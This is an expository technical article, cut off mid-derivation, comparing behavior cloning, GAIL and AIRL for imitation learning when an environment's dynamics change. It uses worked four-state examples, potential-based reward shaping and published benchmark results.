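# Behavior cloning versus reward-inferring imitation when an environment's dynamics change

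## What do behavior cloning, GAIL and AIRL learn from a demonstration?

In imitation learning, a program learns how to act from recordings of an agent that already acts well. Researchers call the agent the expert and the recordings demonstrations. The expert may be a person steering a robot arm, a driver with a GPS logger in the car, or another program trained earlier. People use imitation learning mostly because many tasks are easier to show than to specify. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a robot can exploit flaws in a hand-written objective, and that unrestricted trial and error can be costly or unsafe.

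Behavior cloning (BC) copies the actions an expert demonstrates. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that explains the expert's behavior, and then trains an agent to score well on it. Both methods may produce the same behavior while the environment stays the same, but the results should differ when it changes, for example when a wall moves, a road closes or a robot loses a leg. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the inference problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Their claim is about the expert's true reward, and an algorithm may extract something different from a limited set of recordings.

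### States, actions and rewards

Most of this work describes an environment as a Markov decision process. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives the standard definition. A state s describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the past would not help predict what happens next. An action a is something the agent can do in that state. The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The reward r is a number the agent receives at each step. It may depend on the state, the action and the next state; a state-only reward depends on the state alone. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

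Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

A four-state environment illustrates this. An agent starts in S, where it has two actions, left and right. Left leads to L and then to the goal G, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. Right leads to R, a dead end where it stays forever. S, L and R give no reward.

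The value of a state is the return from that state under the best policy. With γ = 0.9, V(G) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. L is one step before G and gives no reward, so V(L) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Likewise, V(S) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and V(R) = 0. An expert who knows the environment goes left from S, so every demonstration runs S, L, G, G, G and so on, with the action "left" paired with S.

A policy's occupancy measure also matters for the adversarial methods. It is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. The expert's occupancy is 1 for going left in S, 0.9 for L, and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 for G. The return is the sum of each occupancy times its reward, which here is 8.1 × 1 = 8.1. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same return whatever the reward is, so an imitator can match an expert's score without anyone knowing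 what the expert was trying to maximize.

### Copying the actions

Behavior cloning treats the demonstrations as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct answers. The programmer picks a policy π_θ with adjustable parameters θ, often a neural network, and sets θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximize over θ: Σ log π_θ(a | s), summed over the recorded pairs (s, a).

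For continuous actions such as motor torques, programmers often minimize the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action instead.

The objective has a second reading. Gleave and Toyer write the probability of a whole trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, as a product: the probability of the starting state, times the dynamics at each step, times the policy at each step. Take the logarithm and the product becomes a sum:

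log p(trajectory) = log p(s₀) + Σ log T(s′ | s, a) + Σ log π_θ(a | s).

Only the last sum contains θ, and the dynamics terms are constant. So a clone that maximizes the likelihood of single actions also maximizes the likelihood of the expert's whole trajectories. Cloning therefore needs no simulator or practice runs, but the clone does not learn where an action leads. In the four-state example, the best clone goes left in S with probability 1, and its choice does not depend on L or G.

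Cloning is prone to drift, also called covariate shift, even when the environment never changes. Each small error can carry the clone to a state that the demonstrations barely cover, where the next error is more likely. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the worst-case loss as order T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate on the expert's own states, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the loss. Drift is often milder in practice, and the same paper reports that plain cloning does well on the simulated benchmarks common in the field. DAgger, a standard remedy, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset.

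Changed dynamics are a different problem because the learner can take the expert's exact action in a state that every demonstration contains and still end up somewhere else. Suppose the two exits of S are swapped, so that left leads to the dead end R and right leads to L, while the rewards stay the same. The best return is still 8.1, by going right, but the clone goes left, lands in R and earns 0.

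The clone copies the expert perfectly at S, the only state where there is a choice to make, so drift does not cause this failure. A thousand more demonstrations from the original environment would still teach it to go left, and so would DAgger if the expert answered with the old exits in mind. The expert's own policy, run unaltered after the swap, would also earn 0. Gammelli and colleagues make the general point that a policy that is optimal for the expert may not be optimal for an agent with different dynamics, morphology or capabilities.

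### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would make the observed behavior optimal, or nearly so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy with a high return. According to Gammelli and colleagues, most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward to account better for the expert's behavior and retraining the learner's policy on the adjusted reward, until they converge. The retraining step is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so the method, unlike cloning, needs a model of the dynamics or an environment to practice in.

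The textbook illustrates the appeal of inferring a reward with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone might learn to turn right at one particular intersection, but that would not help it at an intersection the expert never visited. A learner that inferred a reward for high speed limits and few stop signs could still choose a sensible route there. This benefit is in unfamiliar parts of an unchanged city, which is closer to the problem of drift than to that of a closed road. The example also assumes that the learner knows where the roads lead. To choose a route, the learner has to combine the reward with the dynamics, and after a change it needs the new dynamics.

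The harder difficulty is that behavior does not pin down the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the expert's included. There are less trivial cases too. In the four-state example, at least three rewards make left the better choice in S, and by the same margin:

- 1 for every step spent in G, which is the true reward;
- 9 for the single visit to L, and nothing anywhere else;
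- 8.1 for the act of going left in S, whatever comes after it.

Each gives left a value of 8.1 and right a value of 0. Gleave and Toyer note that some differences between candidate rewards are harmless, since doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Many others change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached, so studying the demonstrations won't reveal them.

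Most current methods handle part of this with the maximum-entropy assumption, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. The expert on this view does not always choose the best action. It chooses better actions more often, and how much more often depends on how much better they are. Where each action has one certain outcome, the model is short:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(total reward of the trajectory).

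Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, such as speed or distance from a wall. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average feature totals, this exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning it is as random as the match allows and adds no further assumptions.

When outcomes are partly a matter of chance, the formula needs care, because maximizing entropy over whole trajectories would credit the agent with randomness that belongs to the environment and would tilt it toward gambles. Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The agent then maximizes its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and its policy takes the form

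π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s plus the discounted rewards and bonuses that follow.

Because behavior is now described by a probability model, the reward can be inferred by fitting that model to the demonstrations. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, derives how to adjust the reward. Roughly, the algorithm raises the reward on states and actions that the expert visits more often than the current model does, lowers it on those that the model visits more often, and stops when the frequencies match.

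The four-state example has only one real choice. Under the true reward, Q is 8.1 for left and 0 for right, so the model predicts that the expert goes left with probability e^8.1/(e^8.1 + 1), or about 0.9997. Under a reward of zero everywhere, that probability is 0.5. Ten demonstrations that all go left have a probability of about 0.997 under the true reward and 1 in 1,024 under the zero reward, so the trivial zero reward no longer fits the demonstrations as well as the true one. The scale of the reward now matters as well. If the true reward is divided by ten, the model predicts that the expert goes left only 69 percent of the time, so the scale in effect measures how reliable the expert is.

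The assumption treats every lapse by the expert as a random mistake. That suits an expert who sometimes slips, but if the expert has a consistent bad habit, the fit will treat the habit as something the expert wanted.

It also leaves the three rewards in the list exactly tied. They give left and right the same Q, so they give the same action probabilities and the same likelihood for any set of demonstrations from this environment. Fu and colleagues point out that many optimal policies can explain a set of demonstrations, and many rewards can explain an optimal policy. The maximum-entropy model removes the ambiguity about policies, because it predicts a single policy for each reward, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity about rewards.

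This hardly matters for imitation in the original environment. Gammelli and colleagues show that, for weights of bounded size, if a learner's average discounted feature totals lie within ε of the expert's, its return lies within ε of the expert's return. This holds even when the recovered weights are wrong. But those totals depend on the dynamics, so the guarantee covers only the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) similarly note in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers model travelers' routes, that a reward reproducing drivers' current behavior need not support a credible forecast of what they do once a road closes.

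### What GAIL and AIRL add

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) in 2016. It trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's. GAIL rewards the policy for behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Because the policy acts in the environment during training, it receives feedback on the states its own actions lead to, unlike a policy trained by behavior cloning.

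Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) also trains a policy against a discriminator, but it builds the discriminator from a reward function and a separate term for potential shaping, a kind of change to a reward that doesn't affect which policy is best if the dynamics stay fixed. After training, the researcher can extract the reward function and use it elsewhere. Fu and colleagues say GAIL, by contrast, is meant only to recover the expert's policy.

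Behavior cloning produces a policy. GAIL also produces a policy, which it learns by acting in the environment, and a discriminator that may or may not be useful after training. AIRL produces a policy and a reward function.

### Three ways to test a changed environment

Studies of imitation under changed dynamics have a source environment, where the expert gave its demonstrations, and a target environment, which has the same true reward but different dynamics. In these studies, "transfer" can mean any of at least three procedures, which differ greatly in what they let the learner do.

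In *frozen-policy transfer*, the experimenter takes the final policy from training in the source and runs it in the target without updating it. The test works for any method that produces a policy. In the four-state example, every policy that goes left in S scores 0, whether it came from cloning, GAIL or AIRL. A good score means that the old behavior happens to work in the target, or that the policy already responds to something that reveals the change.

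In *reward transfer*, the experimenter keeps the recovered reward, discards the old policy, and trains or plans a new one in the target environment. The learner gets no new demonstrations, but it gets as much practice in the changed environment as reinforcement learning requires. Behavior cloning can't be used here because it doesn't recover a reward. The result depends on which of the tied rewards the algorithm recovered. With a reward on G or on L, the new policy goes right after the swap and earns the full 8.1. With a reward on the act of going left, the new policy goes left again and does no better than the clone, despite the extra training.

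*Imitation in the target* means running the imitation algorithm in the changed environment with demonstrations from the source. The learner practices in the target and compares itself with the expert's recordings, though some of the recorded actions may now be wrong. After the swap, a GAIL learner that goes left resembles the expert only in S, while one that goes right resembles the expert in every state after S but not in S. The cloning objective involves only the recordings, so rerunning cloning in the target gives the same clone and the same result of 0.

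Many studies also train an oracle, a policy that learns in the target environment from the true reward, to show what score is attainable. In the example, the oracle scores 8.1.

Results from different procedures often appear in one table. Fu and colleagues used two simulated tasks. In one, a maze's wall shifts so that the way around it is on the right instead of the left. In the other, a four-legged "ant" has its two front legs shrunk and disabled. For both tasks, they used AIRL's learned reward to train a new policy in the changed environment, but they transferred GAIL's policy without retraining it. A gap between the two methods' scores could therefore come from the reward, the extra training, or both. The comparison included an oracle but no cloned policy.

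## Can the reward inside GAIL be reused?

When Fu and colleagues tested GAIL in the altered maze and on the disabled ant, they reused its trained policy but not its reward. A researcher could instead train a new policy in the target environment, using the discriminator's output as the reward. Whether the new policy would optimize for the expert's goal depends on what the discriminator's output measures once GAIL's training ends.

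### Imitation as matching visits

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) objected that the repeated retraining in inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, and that researchers often use the resulting reward only to produce a policy. They asked what policy this process produces, hoping to learn it directly.

Their version of the inference problem allows any function of state and action as the reward. (They write about costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) It looks for the reward r that puts the expert furthest ahead of its best rival:

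maximize over r: expert's return under r − max over π [return of π under r + H(π)] − ψ(r).

H(π) is the entropy bonus from the maximum causal entropy model. ψ is a penalty that the researcher chooses to stop r from fitting chance patterns in the recordings.

A return is the sum of occupancy times reward, so the expert's lead over a policy π is Σ (ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)) r(s, a), where ρ_E and ρ_π are the two occupancy measures. Suppose there is no penalty. If π takes some action in some state less often than the expert does, a reward on that pair puts the expert ahead, and a larger reward puts it further ahead, without limit. The only policy that no reward can expose in this way has the expert's occupancy everywhere. Ho and Ermon prove that reinforcement learning on the inferred reward produces exactly this policy. With a penalty the match is approximate, and the two stages collapse into one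 problem:

minimize over π: d(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π),

where d measures the mismatch in a way that depends on ψ. The reward has dropped out of the problem. In the language of optimization it was a set of Lagrange multipliers, one price for each state-action pair where the occupancies might disagree.

An occupancy measure also determines its policy, since π(a | s) is the share of visits to s in which the agent takes a. In the four-state example, the expert never goes right from S, so the matching policy always goes left, as the clone does. With unlimited demonstrations and a flexible enough network, cloning and occupancy matching produce the same behavior in every state the expert visits. In an unchanged environment, any difference between them comes from limited data or a limited network.

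### The training loop

Exact matching is impractical in a large environment because it would forbid the learner from visiting any state-action pair missing from the recordings, and a finite set of recordings misses most pairs. Earlier algorithms instead matched averages of hand-chosen features, which scales well but fails when the features leave out something that mattered to the expert.

Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that turns d into the score of a classifier. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert (they label it the other way round). Then

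d = max over D: E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))].

The first term is high when D is high on the expert's pairs, and the second when D is low on the learner's. Up to a constant, the maximum equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. GAIL repeats three steps:

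1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the policy's.
3. Take one reinforcement learning step, using −log(1 − D(s, a)) as the reward.

For the last step, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in each update. They set λ, the weight on the entropy bonus, to zero on every task but one.

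For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). In the four-state example, a learner that goes left half the time has half the expert's occupancy on left-in-S, L and G, so D is 2/3 there and the reward is −log(1/3), or about 1.10. The expert never goes right and never visits R, so D and the reward are both 0 there. The policy step makes left more likely, which changes the learner's occupancy and therefore the best discriminator. The loop reaches equilibrium when the two occupancies match. The derivation identifies this equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that alternating steps on two neural networks will reach it.

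### GAIL and cloning in an unchanged environment

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and two feature-matching methods on nine simulated control tasks. They trained the experts with TRPO on the true reward and gave every learner a network of the same size. The scores below are for cloning and GAIL with the fewest and the most demonstrations they tried. Higher scores are better, including on Reacher, where all scores are negative.

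| Task | Demonstrations | BC | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 / 10 | 72 / 177 | 200 / 200 | 200 |
| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 51 / 3,384 | 3,614 / 3,561 | 3,571 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | −494 / 3,719 | 4,516 / 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 32 / 1,599 | 4,878 / 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 1,612 / 3,236 | 3,187 / 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 1,397 / 5,661 | 10,201 / 10,362 | 9,575 |
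| Reacher (λ = 0) | 4 / 18 | −11.0 / −4.8 | −67.2 / −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL also beat cloning on acrobot and mountain car, the two tasks not shown. The exception was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored worse than a random policy, which scores −43. An entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32, still well behind cloning. With 18 demonstrations, the best setting of the bonus brought GAIL to −5.0, about level with cloning.

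The large gaps elsewhere need careful interpretation. Each demonstration held only about 50 state-action pairs, so "four demonstrations" means some 200 examples. The clone trained on 70 percent of them and used the rest to decide when to stop. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) copied this setup in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and explain that it keeps one time step in every 20 to make imitation harder. They report that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full recordings. The clone's scores are also erratic. On Walker it scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but 1,264 with 18. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs only on the four smallest tasks, so on the others a lucky or unlucky run could change a score a lot.

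GAIL needs few demonstrations, but it also needs a lot of practice in the environment. It used 25 million steps on HalfCheetah and 75 million on Humanoid, while cloning used none. Ho and Ermon report that this much practice is comparable to what the expert needed to learn from the true reward.

Theory has since become kinder to cloning. The worst-case loss of T²ε that *Feedback in Imitation Learning* gives for drift suggests that long tasks should defeat it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that much of this pessimism comes from the way earlier analyses counted errors. They study cloning with the usual log-likelihood objective. If the expert is deterministic and the set of policies Π that the learner can represent includes it, then with probability at least 1 − δ

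expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and R is the largest total reward an episode can give. The length of the episode doesn't appear, except through R. The older bound had an extra factor of the length.

The proof counts the episodes in which the clone and the expert disagree at least once. They follow the same path until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is choosing the actions. In an episode with a disagreement, the clone loses at most R in reward, however many mistakes follow. Foster and colleagues then trained clones on a walking robot and an Atari game, with the rewards rescaled, and the clones' shortfall didn't grow as the episodes got longer.

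This doesn't contradict the scores in the table. With four thinned demonstrations and a neural network, log|Π| is large compared with n, so the bound guarantees little. It also assumes that the learner uses one network for all time steps. If the expert acts partly at random, the guaranteed loss shrinks only as 1/√n. The policy class also has to contain the expert, although *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later guarantee that replaces this condition with a penalty for how far the class falls short.

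Foster and colleagues do not run GAIL either, and the rivals they consider are interactive methods such as DAgger. But their lower bound also covers learners that know the dynamics, so no method can beat cloning across all problems by practicing in the environment. Practice can still help on particular classes of problem. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) cites one algorithm that uses practice to cut the demonstrations needed by a factor of the square root of the episode length, and *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) proves bounds on both the demonstrations and the practice an adversarial learner needs. Cloning is also weak when the expert is noisy. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), the number of demonstrations needed can then grow exponentially with the length of the task unless the learner can query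 the expert.

In an unchanged environment, GAIL's advantage over behavior cloning is largest when there are few expert recordings and the agent can easily practice. Practice alone could explain this advantage, even if GAIL infers nothing about what the expert wanted.

### What remains in the discriminator

Fu and colleagues argue against reusing GAIL's reward. When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator can only guess, so it outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The reward is then −log 0.5, about 0.69, everywhere. If a researcher reuses it in the four-state environment after the exits of S have swapped, every policy earns 0.69/(1 − 0.9), or 6.9, so training does not favor the exit that leads to the goal.

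The argument applies to an ideal end point, and two details complicate it. First, the formula ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π) is undefined where neither the expert nor the learner goes. In the example, that means R and the action of going right, so a trained network could output anything there, and a new policy would need those outputs after the swap. Second, if the entropy bonus has a weight λ above zero, training can't settle on a perfectly flat reward, because the policy would then do best by acting at random. The discriminator has to keep some slope to hold the policy near the expert. That slope is informative, but GAIL cannot identify the expert's own reward among the many that fit the source environment equally well.

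In practice, GAIL training stops short of the ideal, and the discriminator it leaves can be a worse reward than a constant. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) trained GAIL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained another policy from scratch on the true reward and kept its data from every iteration, so the data ranged from clumsy to skilled behavior. They then used each saved discriminator to score all of this data.

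Early discriminators were better at distinguishing the clumsy data from the expert's than the converged one, which gave the clumsy data a higher reward than the skilled data. GAIL's own policy still performed well, averaging 4,252 on this task in the reported runs, against 3,930 for the expert.

Luo and colleagues attribute the reversal to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill while it trains on a new one. The discriminator trains against a policy that keeps changing. By the end, it has spent many iterations separating near-expert running from expert running, and its recent training data contains nothing like a robot flailing on the ground. Part of the reversal may also be correct classification. The skilled data came from a different policy, so a low score correctly marks it as not the expert's, but that score doesn't measure how well the robot runs.

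The evidence for the reversal is a pair of plots from one task. In a more direct test of reuse, Luo and colleagues trained new policies on GAIL's final reward for HalfCheetah and three other simulated robots. None reached the expert's level, even though the dynamics had not changed.

Their remedy includes averaging the rewards from all the saved discriminators. The four-state example shows why old ones might help. The discriminator for the learner that went left half the time gives a reward of 1.10 for going left in S and for being in L or G. After the swap, going left earns 1.10 once and then nothing, while going right earns nothing at first and then 1.10 at every step, for a total of 9.9. A new policy trained on this discriminator would go to the goal, while one trained on the converged discriminator would have no reason to prefer either direction. In Luo and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment,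 averaging alone was enough to train a new policy in the original environment, but the robot learned nothing once they changed gravity, so forgetting is only one of the obstacles.

### Rewards that favor staying alive

The third problem concerns tasks that can end. When a simulated robot falls over, the episode usually stops, which amounts to a reward of zero from then on. Kostrikov and colleagues noticed that this makes the sign of the discriminator's reward matter a great deal. GAIL's −log(1 − D) is never negative, so continuing always yields at least as much reward as stopping. Some implementations instead use log D, which is never positive, so each further step lowers the total reward and the agent has an incentive to end the episode early.

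Their small example has a start state, a middle state and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes straight through, while a second policy steps from the middle back to the start once before finishing. With a discriminator that is optimal for these two behaviors, D is 0.5 for the first step and 2/3 for the step into the goal, which gives rewards of about 0.69 and 1.10. The step back earns about 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10, or about 1.78. The second policy collects the first reward twice, so its return is about 2.44. GAIL's reward therefore gives the detour a higher return than the expert's path.

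They also trained a policy on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, with D fixed at 0.5 for every state and action and no demonstrations. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioral cloning. A constant reward of 0.69 per step was enough to teach the robot not to fall. On a task like this, the flat discriminator that theory expects at the end of training still gives some behavior more total reward than others, but the difference comes from the reward formula and the rule for ending episodes, not from the expert.

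The bias is harmful when a task should be finished quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues recorded people in a virtual reality headset guiding a simulated arm to touch a block, or to push one block against another, in as few steps as possible. Even with 600 of these demonstrations, a learner using −log(1 − D) failed completely. Their algorithm, discriminator-actor-critic, marks in the state when an episode is over and has the discriminator score that state too, so the reward for finishing is learned. It quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but it also needs this correction. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the learner tends to end its episodes early.

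This creates a confound when the dynamics change. Suppose a researcher retrains a walking robot in a target environment on a discriminator's reward, and the robot walks. If falling ends the episode and the reward is always positive, some of that success would have come with any positive reward. Kostrikov and colleagues raise the same problem with GAIL's results in environments whose dynamics don't change. Training another policy in the same target environment on a constant positive reward would show how much of the score came from the demonstrations.

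Even with the sign corrected, the discriminator does not estimate the expert's goal, because its output still depends on the policy it last trained against. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because GAIL does not recover the reward function. This leaves only the policy, which GAIL fitted to the source environment, to carry to a new one.

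## How does AIRL separate the expert's goal from the environment?

Fu and colleagues built AIRL to recover a reward that researchers can use for training in a changed environment. Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator gives the same output everywhere, so the algorithm has to store the reward elsewhere. A reward that explains the expert perfectly may also depend on the source environment's layout, in which case training on it after a change reproduces the old behavior. To avoid this dependence on layout, AIRL starts from a 1999 theorem about reward shaping.

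### Potential shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. If the only reward is at the goal, an untrained agent may wander for a long time before finding it, so programmers add rewards along the way. These can encourage the wrong behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes a description of an experiment in which two researchers trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

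Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Pick any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add to the reward for each step

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back down. Add up the discounted hints along any endless path from s₀:

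(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except the first cancels, so the total is −Φ(s₀). The return of every policy that starts in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason. In a task without discounting, the final state needs a potential of zero.

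Ng and colleagues also proved that if the added reward does not have this form, then for some dynamics and some true reward it changes which policies are best. Potential shaping is therefore the only addition guaranteed to preserve the best policies when the dynamics are unknown. Rescaling the whole reward by a positive number also preserves them. In a particular environment, other changes may preserve them too, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to cover all such changes for each task.

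This helps a programmer who designs a reward, but it is a problem for anyone trying to infer one. An expert with the true reward and an expert with a shaped version of it behave identically, so no number of demonstrations from one environment can distinguish them. The three tied rewards in the four-state example differ only by shaping. The true reward is 1 for every step in G. If G has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 9 for the visit to L and 0 everywhere else. If L's potential is then raised to 9, the shaped reward becomes 8.1 for going left in S.

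### Where a shaped reward fails

The cancellation works along any path, so it doesn't depend on the dynamics. It may then seem odd that shaping causes trouble when the dynamics change. The trouble comes from how the learner stores the reward. Fu and colleagues consider an environment where each action has one certain outcome T(s, a), and a learned reward that takes only the state and the action as inputs:

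r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s).

The next state is no longer an input because, in the source, the action determines it. This makes the source dynamics T part of the reward. If an action leads to a different state in the target, r̂ still rewards the action based on the state it led to in the source.

The clearest case sets the potential Φ equal to the expert's value function V. In the four-state example, this gives potentials of 8.1 for S, 9 for L, 10 for G and 0 for R.

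| Step in the source | True reward | γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, left, to L | 0 | 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 | 0 |
| S, right, to R | 0 | 0 − 8.1 = −8.1 | −8.1 |
| L to G | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| G to G | 1 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| R to R | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

This reward is about as helpful as possible for an agent learning in the source environment. Every best action earns 0 and the only mistake earns −8.1 immediately, so the agent never has to look ahead. Going left is better than going right by 8.1, the same margin as under the true reward.

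If we swap the exits of S and train a new policy on the stored rewards, going left earns 0 and leads to R, where the agent earns 0 forever. Going right earns −8.1 and leads to L and G, where the agent also earns 0. The new policy therefore goes left, stays in the dead end, and gets a true return of 0. The clone does the same without retraining. A policy trained on the true reward, which depends only on the state, goes right and earns 8.1.

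The same shaped reward would have been harmless if the learner had computed it from the state the agent actually reaches. After the swap, going left would carry a penalty of 8.1, because it leads to R, and going right would carry no penalty.

The shaped reward in the table is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. Under the maximum-entropy model, retraining on the advantage matches cloning exactly. The expert's policy in this model is π_E(a | s) = exp(A(s, a)), if V includes the bonus for randomness, so the advantage is log π_E. Suppose an agent in some other environment maximizes log π_E plus the entropy bonus. If the value of every next state is zero, then Q(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), and the agent's policy is proportional to exp(Q), which is π_E itself. The value of the current state is then log Σ π_E(a | s) = log 1 = 0,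 which is consistent with the assumption. This calculation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so an agent that retrains on the expert's advantages in any environment ends up with the policy the expert used in the source, which a perfect clone has from the start.

### AIRL's discriminator

AIRL's discriminator has an unusual form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a function the algorithm trains, and π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's current policy gives to the action. The algorithm can calculate that probability exactly, so it inserts it into the formula instead of learning it. Chelsea Finn and colleagues proposed the idea in 2016 for whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that scoring whole trajectories gave very noisy estimates and poor learning, so they score one step at a time.

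This form of the discriminator keeps the reward from becoming flat. When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But D is 0.5 only when exp f(s, a) equals π(a | s), which by then is the expert's policy. So f equals log π_E and still distinguishes good actions from bad ones.

The policy's reward during training is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to

f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

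The −log π term is the entropy bonus when averaged over the learner's own actions, so the policy is solving the maximum-entropy problem with f as the reward. At the end of training, the combined reward f − log π is zero at every step, so a researcher who wants to reuse the learned reward has to keep f and leave out −log π.

An f that depends on both the state and the action is still no use in a changed environment, because the f that AIRL recovers is log π_E, the expert's advantage in the source environment. Fu and colleagues call this "a heavily *entangled* reward". A GAIL policy and a perfect AIRL reward in this form both describe only what the expert does in each state of the source environment.

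### Splitting the reward from the value

AIRL's second change is to build f from two functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms are potential shaping, with h as the potential. The algorithm trains g and h together, and the researcher then keeps g as the reward and discards h.

The example shows why f needs both g and the shaping term. At S, f has to be 0 for left and −8.1 for right. g depends only on the state, so it gives S a single number and cannot produce this difference. The shaping term can, because the two actions lead to different states. With h(L) = 9 and h(R) = 0, the difference is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. h captures the source environment's layout, which leaves g equal to 1 for G and 0 for the other three states. A new policy trained on this g after the swap goes right.

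If g can also depend on the action, g and h don't have to separate the goal from the environment in this way. For example, g could be −8.1 for going right and h could be zero everywhere. This fits the demonstrations just as well, and a policy trained on it goes left after the swap. Fu and colleagues tested both versions, called state-only and state-action AIRL below.

They prove that, under conditions discussed below, training that reaches its optimum gives

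g(s) = r(s) + constant and h(s) = V(s) + constant.

The two constants are linked, since raising every reward by c raises every value by c/(1 − γ). Adding a constant to the reward does not change the best policy in a task that never ends, but it can in a task that can end early. Kostrikov and colleagues showed this in Hopper with a constant reward of 0.69 a step.

### The training procedure

AIRL repeats four steps, starting from an untrained policy and discriminator:

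1. Run the policy in the source environment and record the states, actions and next states.
2. Train g and h by logistic regression, so that D separates the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Give each recorded step the reward log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on these rewards with any reinforcement learning method. Fu and colleagues used TRPO, as Ho and Ermon did.

How f behaves along the way follows from the formula for the best discriminator, D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π). Setting this equal to AIRL's form gives

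f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)),

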